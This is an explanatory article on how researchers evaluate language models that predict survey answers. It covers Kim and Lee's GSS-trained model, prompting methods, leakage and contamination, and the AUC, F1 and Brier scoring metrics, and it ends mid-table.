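# Evaluating whether language models can predict public opinion: AUC, population shares and what the scores show

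## Survey answers, and how a language model is made to predict them

Public opinion research estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a few thousand people. Since about 2022, researchers have also tried to predict these answers with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Some researchers want to fill in answers to questions that respondents skipped, or estimate how the public would have answered a question in a year when nobody asked it. Others hope to do without respondents. Some companies already ask an AI system what people would think instead of surveying them, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling.

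Published studies reach very different conclusions about how accurate these predictions are. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on half a century of American survey answers. In the current revision, they report that predicted and observed population shares correlate above 0.98 when the training data include some answers to the question. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially frequent errors for Republicans and Black adults. These findings can both be right, because the two teams obtained their predictions in different ways. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know how a survey produces its own numbers and exactly what the model returned.

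### From a sample to a population share

A probability survey selects people at random, giving every member of the population a known chance of selection, so that a few thousand answers can represent millions of people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) sampled 5,854 members of the center's panel of randomly selected US adults and got answers from 5,119. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, meaning that if the survey were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 estimates would fall within 1.6 points of the figure for all adults. That margin covers only the error from random selection. It doesn't account for the people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out, and counting them lowers the response rate from 87% to 3%.

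Pollsters use weights to correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. A survey weight is the number of people in the population a respondent stands for, relative to other respondents. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. For a July 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) selected every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel but only a random selection of everyone else, then used weights to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of all adults but a fifth of the sample, and 80% of that group agrees with a statement while 50% of everybody else does. The raw count gives 56% agreement. The weighted proportion, called the population share, is 53%. The population share is still an estimate, so a one-point gap between it and a model's prediction may come from error in the survey rather than in the model.

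Kim and Lee use the General Social Survey (GSS), a nationally representative survey of US adults that has run repeatedly since 1972. Some of its questions take a yes or no, others use a five-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and others have their own scales. To treat thousands of questions the same way, Kim and Lee binarize the answers, coding positive ones such as "agree" and "strongly agree" as 1 and negative or neutral ones as 0. They exclude "don't know" answers and refusals. Every question then yields a probability for each person and a single share for the population, and researchers can plot that share over time as one line.

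Reducing answers to 0 and 1 loses information. A 0 means "did not agree", which is broader than "disagreed". On confidence in Congress, the coding gives 1 to "a great deal" and 0 to both "only some" and "hardly any", so the resulting share leaves out people with moderate confidence, and a different cut would have produced a different trend. The coding also omits how strongly people agree. A predicted probability of 0.95 means that the model rates a positive answer as nearly certain, but it doesn't show whether the person agrees strongly. Kim and Lee say that the binary setting is a "particularly favorable case" for their method and no evidence about finer scales.

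### One person's answer and a population's share

A researcher may want to know how a particular respondent would answer, or what share of the population would agree. A model that predicts one well may not predict the other well. If 70% of adults agree with a statement, a model that gives every person a 0.7 probability of agreeing gets the population share exactly right but can't distinguish supporters from opponents.

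Predictions of individual answers can also become more accurate while the predicted population shares become less accurate. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which started the practice of prompting language models to answer as survey respondents, found this with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It used GPT-3 to predict how participants in the American National Election Studies had voted for president. The predictions matched 85% of individual votes in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, but the gap between the predicted and reported Republican share of the vote grew from 1.3 percentage points to 4.5 and then 6.0. Wrong predictions leave the share unchanged when equal numbers favour each party. In 2020 fewer predictions were wrong, but the errors favoured one party more heavily.

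### Training, prompting, and asking for percentages

One way to get predictions is to train a model on survey answers, adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits what people said. Kim and Lee's model, described at the end of this section, learns from individuals' answers and returns a probability for each person. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, instead fine-tuned an openly available language model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. This model predicts how far a group's answers differ from a reference distribution, which gives percentages for the group but no predictions for its individual members. On opinion surveys of the kinds it had trained on, it was as accurate as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, much larger commercial models from Anthropic. The commercial models did better on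 new questions, so training on survey data seems to help most with questions similar to those in the training data.

Prompting needs no training on survey answers. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each real respondent that included race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They followed it with the opening of a sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the candidates' names as the next words. They then converted each simulated person's probability into a vote, using a cutoff of 0.50. They called the method "silicon sampling". In a further experiment, they gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions in the form of an interview and had it generate the answer to a twelfth. For this experiment they compared only patterns across the whole sample, because a randomly generated answer need not match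 that of the respondent it is modelled on.

Researchers now usually prompt a chat model to give an answer directly. A typical prompt, from *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), names a country and a year, describes one respondent by their answers to several survey questions, and requests a sentence or two of explanation plus the number of one answer option. Each respondent gets a separate prompt, and the model returns a single choice without a probability. Kim and Lee used a similar prompt when they compared their own model with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they also requested a confidence from 0 to 100.

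People who share a profile still disagree, perhaps 70 to 30, but when a model is repeatedly asked to choose one answer for that profile, its answers mostly do not split in that proportion. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put the same question to GPT-4o fifty times for the same simulated person. For 57% of the pairs of person and question, all fifty answers were identical. Counting such answers over a sample therefore comes closer to measuring how many profiles lean towards "agree" than how many people agree. If 70% of the people with each profile agreed, the count could still show 100% agreement.

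Reading the probabilities of the next word, as Argyle and colleagues did, avoids that problem, but these probabilities can partly reflect how the questionnaire presents the options. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of extracting an answer from ten open models, over 32 million simulated responses. They changed how the options were presented, for instance by reversing their order or labelling them with letters, and measured how consistent the predicted answers were on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For their largest models, first-word probabilities scored 0.27, while forcing the model to output one valid option scored 0.74.

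The remaining way is to skip the simulated people and ask the model directly what percentage of a population would choose each option. Jang and colleagues tried this with the same GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions. They measured error by total variation distance, the fraction of predicted answers that would have to move to other options to match the real distribution. The error was 0.46 when they added up simulated respondents and 0.22 when they asked for the percentages in a single request.

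Whether the direct request is better depends on the model. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call adding up simulated individuals "emulation" and the direct request "estimation". They tested both on 59 economic questions, using pairs of models: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and its post-trained version, further trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant. For the largest pair, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, emulation produced an average error of 0.27 with the base model and 0.43 with the post-trained one. With estimation, the post-trained model did better, with an error of 0.19 compared with 0.22 for the base model. Grief-Albert and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between earlier studies comes from treating emulation and estimation as one task. This is plausible, because the disappointing results they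 cite come mostly from post-trained models playing respondents. They could not check whether the pattern holds for the strongest commercial systems, because the developers do not release the base models.

These methods overlap, and the form of their output is what matters for scoring. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark that draws on GSS data, gives the same four models both a single-answer prompt and a distribution prompt. Ahnert and colleagues also ask for a full set of probabilities for one simulated person at a time, which produces much the same kind of output as a trained model does.

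| Source of the prediction | What comes back | What a researcher can score |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on individuals' answers, as in Kim and Lee | A probability of "agree" for each person | Individual predictions, including how well they rank people; the population share, after weighting |
| Prompt with a backstory, reading word probabilities, as in Argyle and colleagues | A probability for each option, for each simulated person | The same |
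| Prompt with a profile, requesting one answer, as in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* | One option for each simulated person | The proportion of people predicted correctly; the population share, by a weighted count |
| Direct request for the distribution, as in Grief-Albert and colleagues | A set of percentages | Only the shares |

AUC, the main score that Kim and Lee report for individuals, measures how well a model ranks people who agree above people who do not. It requires a graded prediction for each person. Yes-or-no predictions only sort people into two groups, and national percentages don't rank individuals at all. When Kim and Lee compare their model with the prompted chat models, they instead use accuracy and a related measure of correct classification.

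### Kim and Lee's model, step by step

The GSS catalogue lists 7,136 variables. Kim and Lee used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort them by type and propose a binary coding, then checked and corrected the labels themselves. They kept 3,699 questions. About 68% of these ask for attitudes or opinions, 27% ask about behaviour (for example, whether someone lived with a spouse before marriage) and 5% test knowledge or ask for facts, so "opinion prediction" describes most of the task but not all of it. The answers come from 68,846 respondents in 33 waves between 1972 and 2021. Each wave questions new people, so the data track the public over time but not individuals.

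The survey data form a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each question. Most of its roughly 255 million cells are empty, because each respondent answers only a fraction of the questions and 60% of the questions appear only once. The model estimates a probability for an empty cell. It takes in the text of the question, an identifier for the respondent and the year of the survey, and turns each into a vector of 50 numbers.

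The question's vector comes from Alpaca-7B, an open language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kim and Lee feed in the question and, instead of using Alpaca's reply, take the 4,096 numbers that represent the text inside the model at its last word. A small trainable layer condenses these to 50. Alpaca stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its own parameters. Questions with similar wording start out with similar vectors, so even a question with no recorded answers starts out close to similarly worded ones.

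The respondent's vector starts as 50 random numbers, independent of Alpaca, and training adjusts them until they help predict the answers that person gave. People with similar patterns of answers end up with similar vectors. Kim and Lee left out demographic traits such as age and race after finding that they made little difference, but kept political ideology and party. The year's vector also starts at random, and training adjusts it to fit the answers given in that wave.

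A network then joins the three vectors into one list of 150 numbers, $x_0$, and passes it through three "cross layers", each of which computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

Here $x_l$ is the list that enters the layer, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are numbers that the network learns, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Because each layer multiplies by the original list again, the output can contain products of several features. Kim and Lee give the example of a question about a vaccine mandate. The answer may depend on the combination of the question's subject, the respondent's conservatism and the presence of a pandemic that year, which a sum of three separate effects could not represent. Three ordinary network layers follow, and a final function converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the probability of "agree".

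For each known answer, training computes a penalty, which is $-\ln p$ if the person agreed and $-\ln(1-p)$ if not, where $p$ is the predicted probability of agreement. A prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the person agreed and 2.30 if not, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. Training then adjusts the respondent and year vectors, the condensing layer and the network to reduce the penalties.

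Alpaca therefore only represents what the questions mean. It receives no information about the respondent and does not role-play anyone. What the model captures about a person comes from that person's other answers, and the vector for somebody who had answered nothing would still be random. This is very different from giving a chat model a paragraph of demographics, and it means that a good score is only partly due to the language model. To get these scores, Kim and Lee withhold some answers from training and predict them: scattered individual answers, all the answers to a question in a given year, or every answer a question ever received.

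## Which answers are hidden from the model

Kim and Lee's three tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which answers they withheld from the model. The table below is a small, invented version of their data, with four people, three questions and two years. As in the GSS, each year has different respondents.

| Year | Person | Should marijuana be legal? | Do same-sex couples have the right to marry? | A great deal of confidence in Congress? |
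|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | Carla | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | Dan | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Imputation hides single cells, such as Ben's answer about marriage. The model can still train on Ana's answer to the same question in the same year, on Carla's and Dan's answers from 2018, and on Ben's answers about marijuana and Congress. Surveys have such gaps when a respondent refuses to answer a question, or when the survey asks only part of its sample a question to keep the interview short.

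Retrodiction hides all the answers to a question from one year. The model sees neither Ana's nor Ben's 2016 answer about marriage, and nothing else in the 2016 data directly shows how many people supported it. The model has to combine the marriage answers from 2018 with Ana's and Ben's other answers. Real gaps of this kind can be very long. The GSS asked one version of its marriage question only between 2006 and 2018, so any 1990 figure for that version has to come from a model.

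Unasked opinion prediction hides every answer to a question, in this example all four answers about marriage. For that question, the model has only the wording, which it can use only through its similarity to the wording of other questions.

None of the tasks hides all of a person's answers. Ben's other answers stay in the training data, and the model's vector for him depends on them. The scores therefore apply to people who have already answered part of the survey, and don't show how well the method would predict the views of people who haven't been interviewed.

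### Ten-fold cross-validation

Kim and Lee use ten-fold cross-validation so that the score depends less on which answers they happen to hide. They divide the data at random into ten groups, train on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until they have predicted every group. For imputation, they divide up the individual answers, of which there are about 14.5 million. For retrodiction, they divide up pairs of a question and a year, such as the question on marriage in 2016. For unasked opinion prediction, they divide up the questions and hide about 370 of the 3,699 in each round.

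Only a tenth of the data is hidden each time, so the model has plenty left to learn from, but a planned survey might provide much less. When Kim and Lee limited the number of questions in the training data, the AUC for imputation was 0.83 with 50 questions and peaked at 0.88 with 200. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Most GSS questions appear in only one year, so hiding that year in a retrodiction test hides the question entirely and turns the task into unasked opinion prediction. This probably explains why Kim and Lee report two AUCs for retrodiction, 0.862 and 0.829, a difference they don't comment on. Their breakdown of the higher figure covers about 12 million hidden answers. The lower figure also appears in an analysis of a single round with 1.43 million hidden answers, and ten rounds of that size would total about 14 million. The extra two million or so are probably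 answers to questions with no other year to learn from. If so, including them lowers the AUC by about 0.03 without any change to the model.

Kim and Lee also sort the hidden years by their position relative to the years left in training. Backcasting predicts a year before the earliest training year, interpolation a year between training years, and forecasting a year after the latest. The AUCs are close, at 0.842 for backcasting, 0.868 for interpolation and 0.852 for forecasting. But 71% of the hidden answers are interpolations, and nearly two thirds of all hidden answers are interpolations with a training year at most three years away. Estimating an answer for 2016 from 2014 and 2018 is much easier than estimating support for same-sex marriage in the 1970s. Backcasts over eight years or more make up about 4% of the test. Their AUC of 0.835 is encouraging, although the category doesn't separate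 eight-year gaps from much longer ones.

The hidden years also differ from real gaps because the GSS included the question in those years. Kim and Lee point out that survey designers tend to add questions about a social change after the public has taken an interest in it. The test therefore covers years when an issue seemed worth asking about, while retrodiction is mainly used for years when it may not have.

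### Answers that are not missing by chance

The same concern applies to individual answers, because people who skip a question may differ from those who answer it. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Answers are missing completely at random (MCAR) when each is equally likely to be missing, as when a survey randomly chooses who gets a question. They are missing at random (MAR) when their chance of being missing depends only on information in the data. For example, if older people skip a question more often and the survey records age, comparing people of the same age removes the distortion. Answers are missing not at random (MNAR) when that chance depends on something the data don't contain, often the answer itself.

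Data that are missing not at random (MNAR) can make estimates very inaccurate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 respondents support a policy, 400 oppose it, and half of the supporters refuse to say so. The data then contain 300 supporters and 400 opponents. A model with no other information gives each of the 300 people who refused a 43% chance of support, although all of them are supporters. It therefore estimates support in the whole sample at 43%, when the true figure is 60%.

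Hiding answers at random, as in the main imputation test, imitates MCAR. To imitate MAR, Kim and Lee used a regression to predict which answers would be missing, based on variables that nearly everyone had answered. They then hid the 10% of answers with the highest predicted chance of being missing. For MNAR, they based the predictions on age, birth cohort, gender, race, education, income and religion, none of which their model receives. The model's AUC was 0.868 under MCAR, 0.817 under MAR and 0.824 under MNAR. The AUC of matrix factorization, which fills gaps from patterns in the answers without reading the questions, fell similarly, from 0.856 under MCAR to 0.789 under MAR and 0.794 under MNAR.

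Kim and Lee test only a mild form of data missing not at random (MNAR), so their evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that the model can also infer answers in cases of "non-random systematic refusal".

In the simulation, an answer's chance of being hidden depends on the respondent's demographics, not on the answer itself. Demographics also add little to this model's predictions, presumably because people's other answers already reflect them. That would explain why the MNAR score is no lower than the MAR score. The silent supporters in the example are a harder problem, and researchers can't use a survey to score predictions of answers that nobody gave. They could at least imitate the problem by hiding more "agree" than "disagree" answers to the same question.

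### Similar questions left in the training data

Hiding an answer is a fair test only if the remaining data don't reveal it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term leakage for any feature of an evaluation that gives a model information it should not have. It cites a 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in hundreds of machine learning papers.

In a survey, leakage can come from a question that closely resembles the hidden one. The GSS has two versions of its marriage question, one stating that same-sex couples "have the right" to marry and one that they "should have the right". The vectors for the two have a cosine similarity of 0.990, where 1 means they point in the same direction. When Kim and Lee hide every answer to one version, the other has a nine in ten chance of staying in the training data, so the model has usually trained on answers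 to nearly the same question as the "unasked" one. They acknowledge that all their hidden questions are related to others in the GSS, and that they can't tell from the results how the model would do on a new topic such as K-pop.

Kim and Lee ran two checks for this kind of leakage, both on retrodiction. The first concerns modules, thematic blocks of questions that the GSS adds and drops together. The largest, on science, has 195 variables. In a real gap year a whole module is often absent, whereas random hiding leaves most of it in place. They therefore removed whole modules, a tenth of them at a time. Predicted and observed population shares then correlated at r = 0.937, with a mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the gap between the two) of 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points. In the ordinary retrodiction test, the correlation was above 0.98 and the MAE was 0.038.

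The proportion of predictions within three points of the observed share was similar, at 52.1% without the modules and 50.6% in the ordinary test. The average error still rose, so the worst predictions must have become much worse. The two sets of questions differ somewhat, because the module result covers only modules that ran in more than one year, but large errors still matter a great deal to anyone who wants a single figure for a single year. Removing a module can also leave related questions elsewhere. For example, the GSS has two separate modules on mental health.

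For the second check, Kim and Lee took the "have the right" version of the marriage question and removed the 50 questions whose answers correlated most strongly with it. The correlations ranged from 0.645, for the morality of homosexual sex, to 0.271, for birth control for teenagers. The AUC fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the model uses a broad pattern of beliefs to predict answers to the marriage question, but the check did not cover any other question.

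The list also omits the most obvious candidate, the "should have the right" version. The GSS never asked both versions in the same year, and each year has new respondents, so nobody answered both and no correlation can be calculated. This also limits the leak, because the model can't learn from the second version how any particular respondent answered the first. It can still learn how opinion on marriage stood in additional years.

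A stricter test would hide the whole survey. Kim and Lee suggest training on the GSS and predicting answers in another survey, such as the American National Election Studies. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompted models, which have to predict individuals' answers about one construct from their answers about other constructs. Its test items are meant to be new to the models, but that is difficult to guarantee with a language model.

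### Poll results in the language model's training text

Researchers can remove an answer from the survey data, but not from the text a language model has already trained on. That text may include news reports and tables of survey results. Leakage of test material into the training text is called contamination.

In Kim and Lee's model, contamination can enter only through Alpaca's vector for each question, which may encode a leaning towards an answer as well as the question's meaning. When they prompted Alpaca with the marriage question, its reply supported same-sex couples' right to marry. But the vector is the same for every year, so it is poorly suited to conveying a memorized series of annual poll figures.

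Kim and Lee use the 2021 wave to argue against contamination. The web text used to train their language models dates from September 2021 or earlier, so it should not contain people's answers from that year's survey. If the results came from memorized answers, the model should do worse in 2021. In a regression on the AUCs of individual questions, imputation scored 0.030 higher in 2021. The differences for retrodiction (−0.004) and unasked opinion prediction (−0.015) were not statistically significant.

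This does not settle the matter, mainly because AUC is the wrong score for the purpose. News reports give percentages, such as 30% of adults supporting a policy. These help a model predict the population share but not distinguish supporters from opponents, which is all that AUC within one question measures. A model that had memorized every published poll might therefore show no drop in AUC for 2021. Errors in the predicted shares would be more informative, but even they might not rise much, because figures from 2018 would often still be nearly right in 2021. The 2021 wave was also unusual because its response rate was 17%, against an average of 72%, and the pandemic changed how the GSS conducted the survey.

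The argument also doesn't cover earlier years, which matter most for retrodiction. Kim and Lee compare their estimates of past support for same-sex marriage with polls from 1992 onwards, by Gallup, CNN, the *New York Times* and others. These polls are independent of the GSS, but their results were public long before 2021, so the language model's training text may have included them.

Swapping the language model gives better evidence about contamination. With RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model from 2019, the AUC for retrodiction was 0.854, almost the same as Alpaca's 0.862, so anything Alpaca has memorized adds little in that task. For unasked opinion prediction, the AUC was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large and 0.701 with Alpaca. Contamination could matter more there, although a better grasp of the wording would also produce a gap. Survey data collected after Alpaca's training text ends would allow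 a cleaner test, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) already uses a GSS file that runs to 2024.

### Memorized results in prompted models

Contamination is a bigger concern for prompted models, which can put a memorized figure directly into an answer. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall the exact values of major economic indicators from before their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training text ends. Recall was uneven, with no clear pattern across dates and types of data. Most poll results get less coverage than the unemployment rate, so models have probably memorized fewer of them, but a researcher can't easily tell which results a model has memorized.

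Prompt instructions don't hide answers that a model has already learned. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which telling a model to ignore what it knew still left a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance. Naming 2018 in a prompt, as Kim and Lee did with GPT-4o, therefore doesn't hide from the model what people later published about that year.

Studies show that models' exposure to questionnaires varies widely. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires and found strong contamination for the popular ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked 37 models to recall the wording of Lithuanian questionnaire items. The best model came close to the exact wording for only 4.7% of items, and recall had almost no relation to how well a model simulated respondents (a correlation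 of −0.04). This is reassuring about that test, but it doesn't show whether models remember how the public answered the questions.

There is less evidence about the results themselves. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested four models on a global survey whose results came out in early 2024. Three of the models have stated training cutoffs after that date. The study checks for nearly exact predictions for each country, since memorized figures would be expected to produce them. Such predictions would suggest memorization, but their absence is weaker evidence against it, because a model may reproduce a memorized figure only roughly.

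*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, argues that contamination is unlikely to explain its results, partly because performance improves consistently with model size. But larger models also tend to memorize more of their training text, so contamination could also produce that pattern. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, note that earlier synthetic samples came within four percentage points of real results on frequently asked political questions, which are also the questions whose results are published most often.

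One way around the problem is to test models on unpublished data, as Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Averages*. They used a Korean experiment from 2010 in which people said whether they would buy instant noodles under twelve promotions, and which brand they would choose. A baseline that always predicted the overall human purchase rate was off by 1.3 percentage points on average, while the best model was off by 2.3. On the choice of brand, the best model was off by 5.5 points and the baseline by 18. So models can make useful predictions about data they are unlikely to have seen, but not for every kind of answer.

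Another way to hide the answers is to use surveys newer than the model. Ahnert and colleagues included a survey on the 2025 German election. The Llama 3 models and OLMo's training data were public before the fieldwork, and the Qwen models came out shortly afterwards, so the survey's results are unlikely to be in the training text. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, which can be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Given a hint about the date, it produced information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November. The hosts had not announced the meeting until that month.

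Neither approach helps with retrodiction, where the years of interest are in the past and their polls are already public. For that, researchers would need a language model whose training text stops before those years. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes such models and checks them for leaks by asking about historical events before and after the cutoff. Kim and Lee's method works with any language model whose internal vectors are accessible, so a model with an early cutoff could replace Alpaca. But a model trained only on old text may represent questions about recent issues poorly, and researchers often want to recover the history of those questions.

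## AUC: scoring individual predictions without choosing a threshold

For each hidden answer, Kim and Lee's model returns a probability of "agree", such as 0.6, while the person's real answer is either 0 or 1. The simplest way to compare them is to choose a cut-off, usually 0.5, and count every probability above it as a prediction of "agree". Accuracy is then the proportion of predictions that match the real answers.

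The result depends on the cut-off. Suppose three people support a policy and three oppose it, and a model gives them these probabilities of agreeing:

| Real answer | Predicted probabilities of "agree" |
|---|---|
| Agree | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Disagree | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, four of the six predictions are right. The predictions for the supporter at 0.4 and the opponent at 0.7 are wrong. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 corrects the prediction for the supporter and raises accuracy from 4/6 to 5/6, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

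F1, another common score, has the same problem. It combines precision, the proportion of predicted supporters who really are supporters, with recall, the proportion of real supporters whom the model identifies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

At a cut-off of 0.5, precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. At 0.35, precision is 3/4 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.86. F1 also does not count opponents whom the model classifies correctly, so it depends on which answer the researcher codes as 1. Reversing the coding would lower F1 from 0.86 to 0.80 with the same predictions. In survey data this choice can be fairly arbitrary. Among questions that use the same five-step agreement scale, Kim and Lee code agreement as 1 for 211 and disagreement as 1 for 24.

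### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a model performs at every possible cut-off. It uses two rates. The true positive rate is the proportion of supporters whom the model predicts to agree, which is the same as recall. The false positive rate is the proportion of opponents whom the model wrongly predicts to agree. As the cut-off falls, more people count as predicted supporters, and both rates climb from 0 to 1. In the example they climb like this:

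| Cut-off just below | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. AUC is the area under this curve.

The curve moves up by 1/3 each time the cut-off passes a supporter and right by 1/3 each time it passes an opponent. Each move to the right adds a vertical strip to the area under the curve. The strip's height is the proportion of supporters already passed, meaning those who scored higher than that opponent. Only one of the three supporters scored higher than the opponent at 0.7, so that strip has an area of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. All three scored higher than the opponents at 0.3 and 0.2, so those strips add 3/9 each. The total area is 7/9, or 0.78.

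Counting pairs gives the same number. Three supporters and three opponents make nine pairs, and in seven of them the supporter has the higher score. AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen supporter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. With $m$ supporters scoring $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and $n$ opponents scoring $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

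where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Ties count half, so a model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

Ties become very common when a model returns only "agree" or "disagree". AUC then equals the average of the proportion of supporters classified correctly and the proportion of opponents classified correctly. In the example, replacing the probabilities with these two answers would give an AUC of 0.67 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.83 with a cut-off of 0.35. An AUC computed from such answers therefore depends on a cut-off, even if the researcher never sees it.

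An AUC below 0.5 means that the model ranks opponents above supporters more often than not. Kim and Lee's retrodictions of whether people approve of the president's job performance have an AUC of 0.443. One possible reason is that the president's party changes. A model trained on years when liberals approved would rank people the wrong way round in a year when conservatives did.

AUC counts all correctly ranked pairs equally. A supporter at 0.51 and an opponent at 0.49 add as much as a supporter at 0.99 and an opponent at 0.01. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, also prove that swapping any two neighbouring scores in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount, wherever they lie on the scale. In the example, swapping the opponent's 0.7 and the supporter's 0.6 would raise AUC from 7/9 to 8/9. McDermott and colleagues consider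 this equal treatment reasonable for comparing models when nobody has yet decided how to use them. It suits Kim and Lee's purpose, since they test a general method rather than a tool for one decision.

Kim and Lee compute AUC without survey weights, so every recorded answer counts equally. The score measures how well the model ranks the answers in the sample, which may differ from how well it would rank answers from the adult population.

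### Lopsided questions

Accuracy is especially misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 5% of respondents agree with a statement, a model that predicts "disagree" for everyone is 95% accurate without using any information about them. Its AUC is 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score.

Kim and Lee give this as a reason for using AUC, which they call "robust to class imbalance". Adding 27 opponents to the example puts ten at each of the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. AUC is still 0.78, because 70 of the 90 pairs are in the right order. But accuracy at a cut-off of 0.35 falls from 83% to 70%, and F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.38. Predicting "disagree" for everyone would now be 91% accurate.

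AUC stays the same when the share of supporters changes, as long as the scores within each group keep the same distribution. This is because the true positive rate depends only on supporters and the false positive rate only on opponents. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) confirmed this by varying the share of positive cases for six models. AUC stayed nearly constant, apart from small fluctuations when positive cases were extremely rare, while accuracy and F-scores shifted.

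However, AUC doesn't show precision, the share of predicted supporters who are real ones, as *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) points out about ROC curves in general. Anyone using predictions to find the few people who hold a rare opinion would need to know the precision. In the example with 33 people, precision at a cut-off of 0.35 is 23%, down from 75%, although AUC is the same. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a more extreme example, a simulation with few positive cases in which AUC was 0.95 but average precision, which summarizes precision across cut-offs, was 0.32.

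McDermott and colleagues showed that, contrary to widespread belief, the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is not always a better measure than AUC when positive cases are rare. Whatever the balance of answers, the precision-recall area rises more when mistakes are corrected among the highest scores than among lower ones. This is useful for finding likely supporters, but there is no obvious reason to prefer it for describing the whole public. It can also favour improvements for groups in which positive answers are more common.

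When responses to a question are very lopsided, AUC also depends heavily on a few people. If 10 of 1,000 respondents agree, there are 9,900 pairs of one supporter and one non-supporter, but all of them involve the same 10 supporters. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.80 would then have a standard error of about 0.08, compared with 0.014 if the respondents were split evenly. Imbalance doesn't push the expected AUC up or down, but it can make the score for a single question very uncertain.

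Lopsided and evenly split questions can still differ in difficulty. Kim and Lee found that AUC was highest for questions where very few or very many people gave the positive answer, and somewhat lower in between, so a test with more lopsided questions may have a higher average AUC. The mathematical result only compares different mixtures of the same supporters and opponents, while real questions with different levels of support also differ in subject.

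### The right order with the wrong probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model in the original example had halved every probability, the supporters would have 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2, and the opponents 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1. The order would be the same, so AUC would still be 0.78. But the average probability, which is the model's estimate of the share who agree, would fall from 52% to 26%, while the real share is 50%.

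Using AUC avoids the need for a cut-off, but AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are about right. They need to be about right when a researcher estimates a population share by averaging them, which also doesn't require a cut-off.

Log-loss and the Brier score do. Log-loss is Kim and Lee's training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real answer, averaged over the hidden answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the answer:

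$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is the real answer, 0 or 1. Lower is better for both scores. The table compares the original predictions with the halved ones and with a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5.

| Score | Original | Halved | 0.5 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
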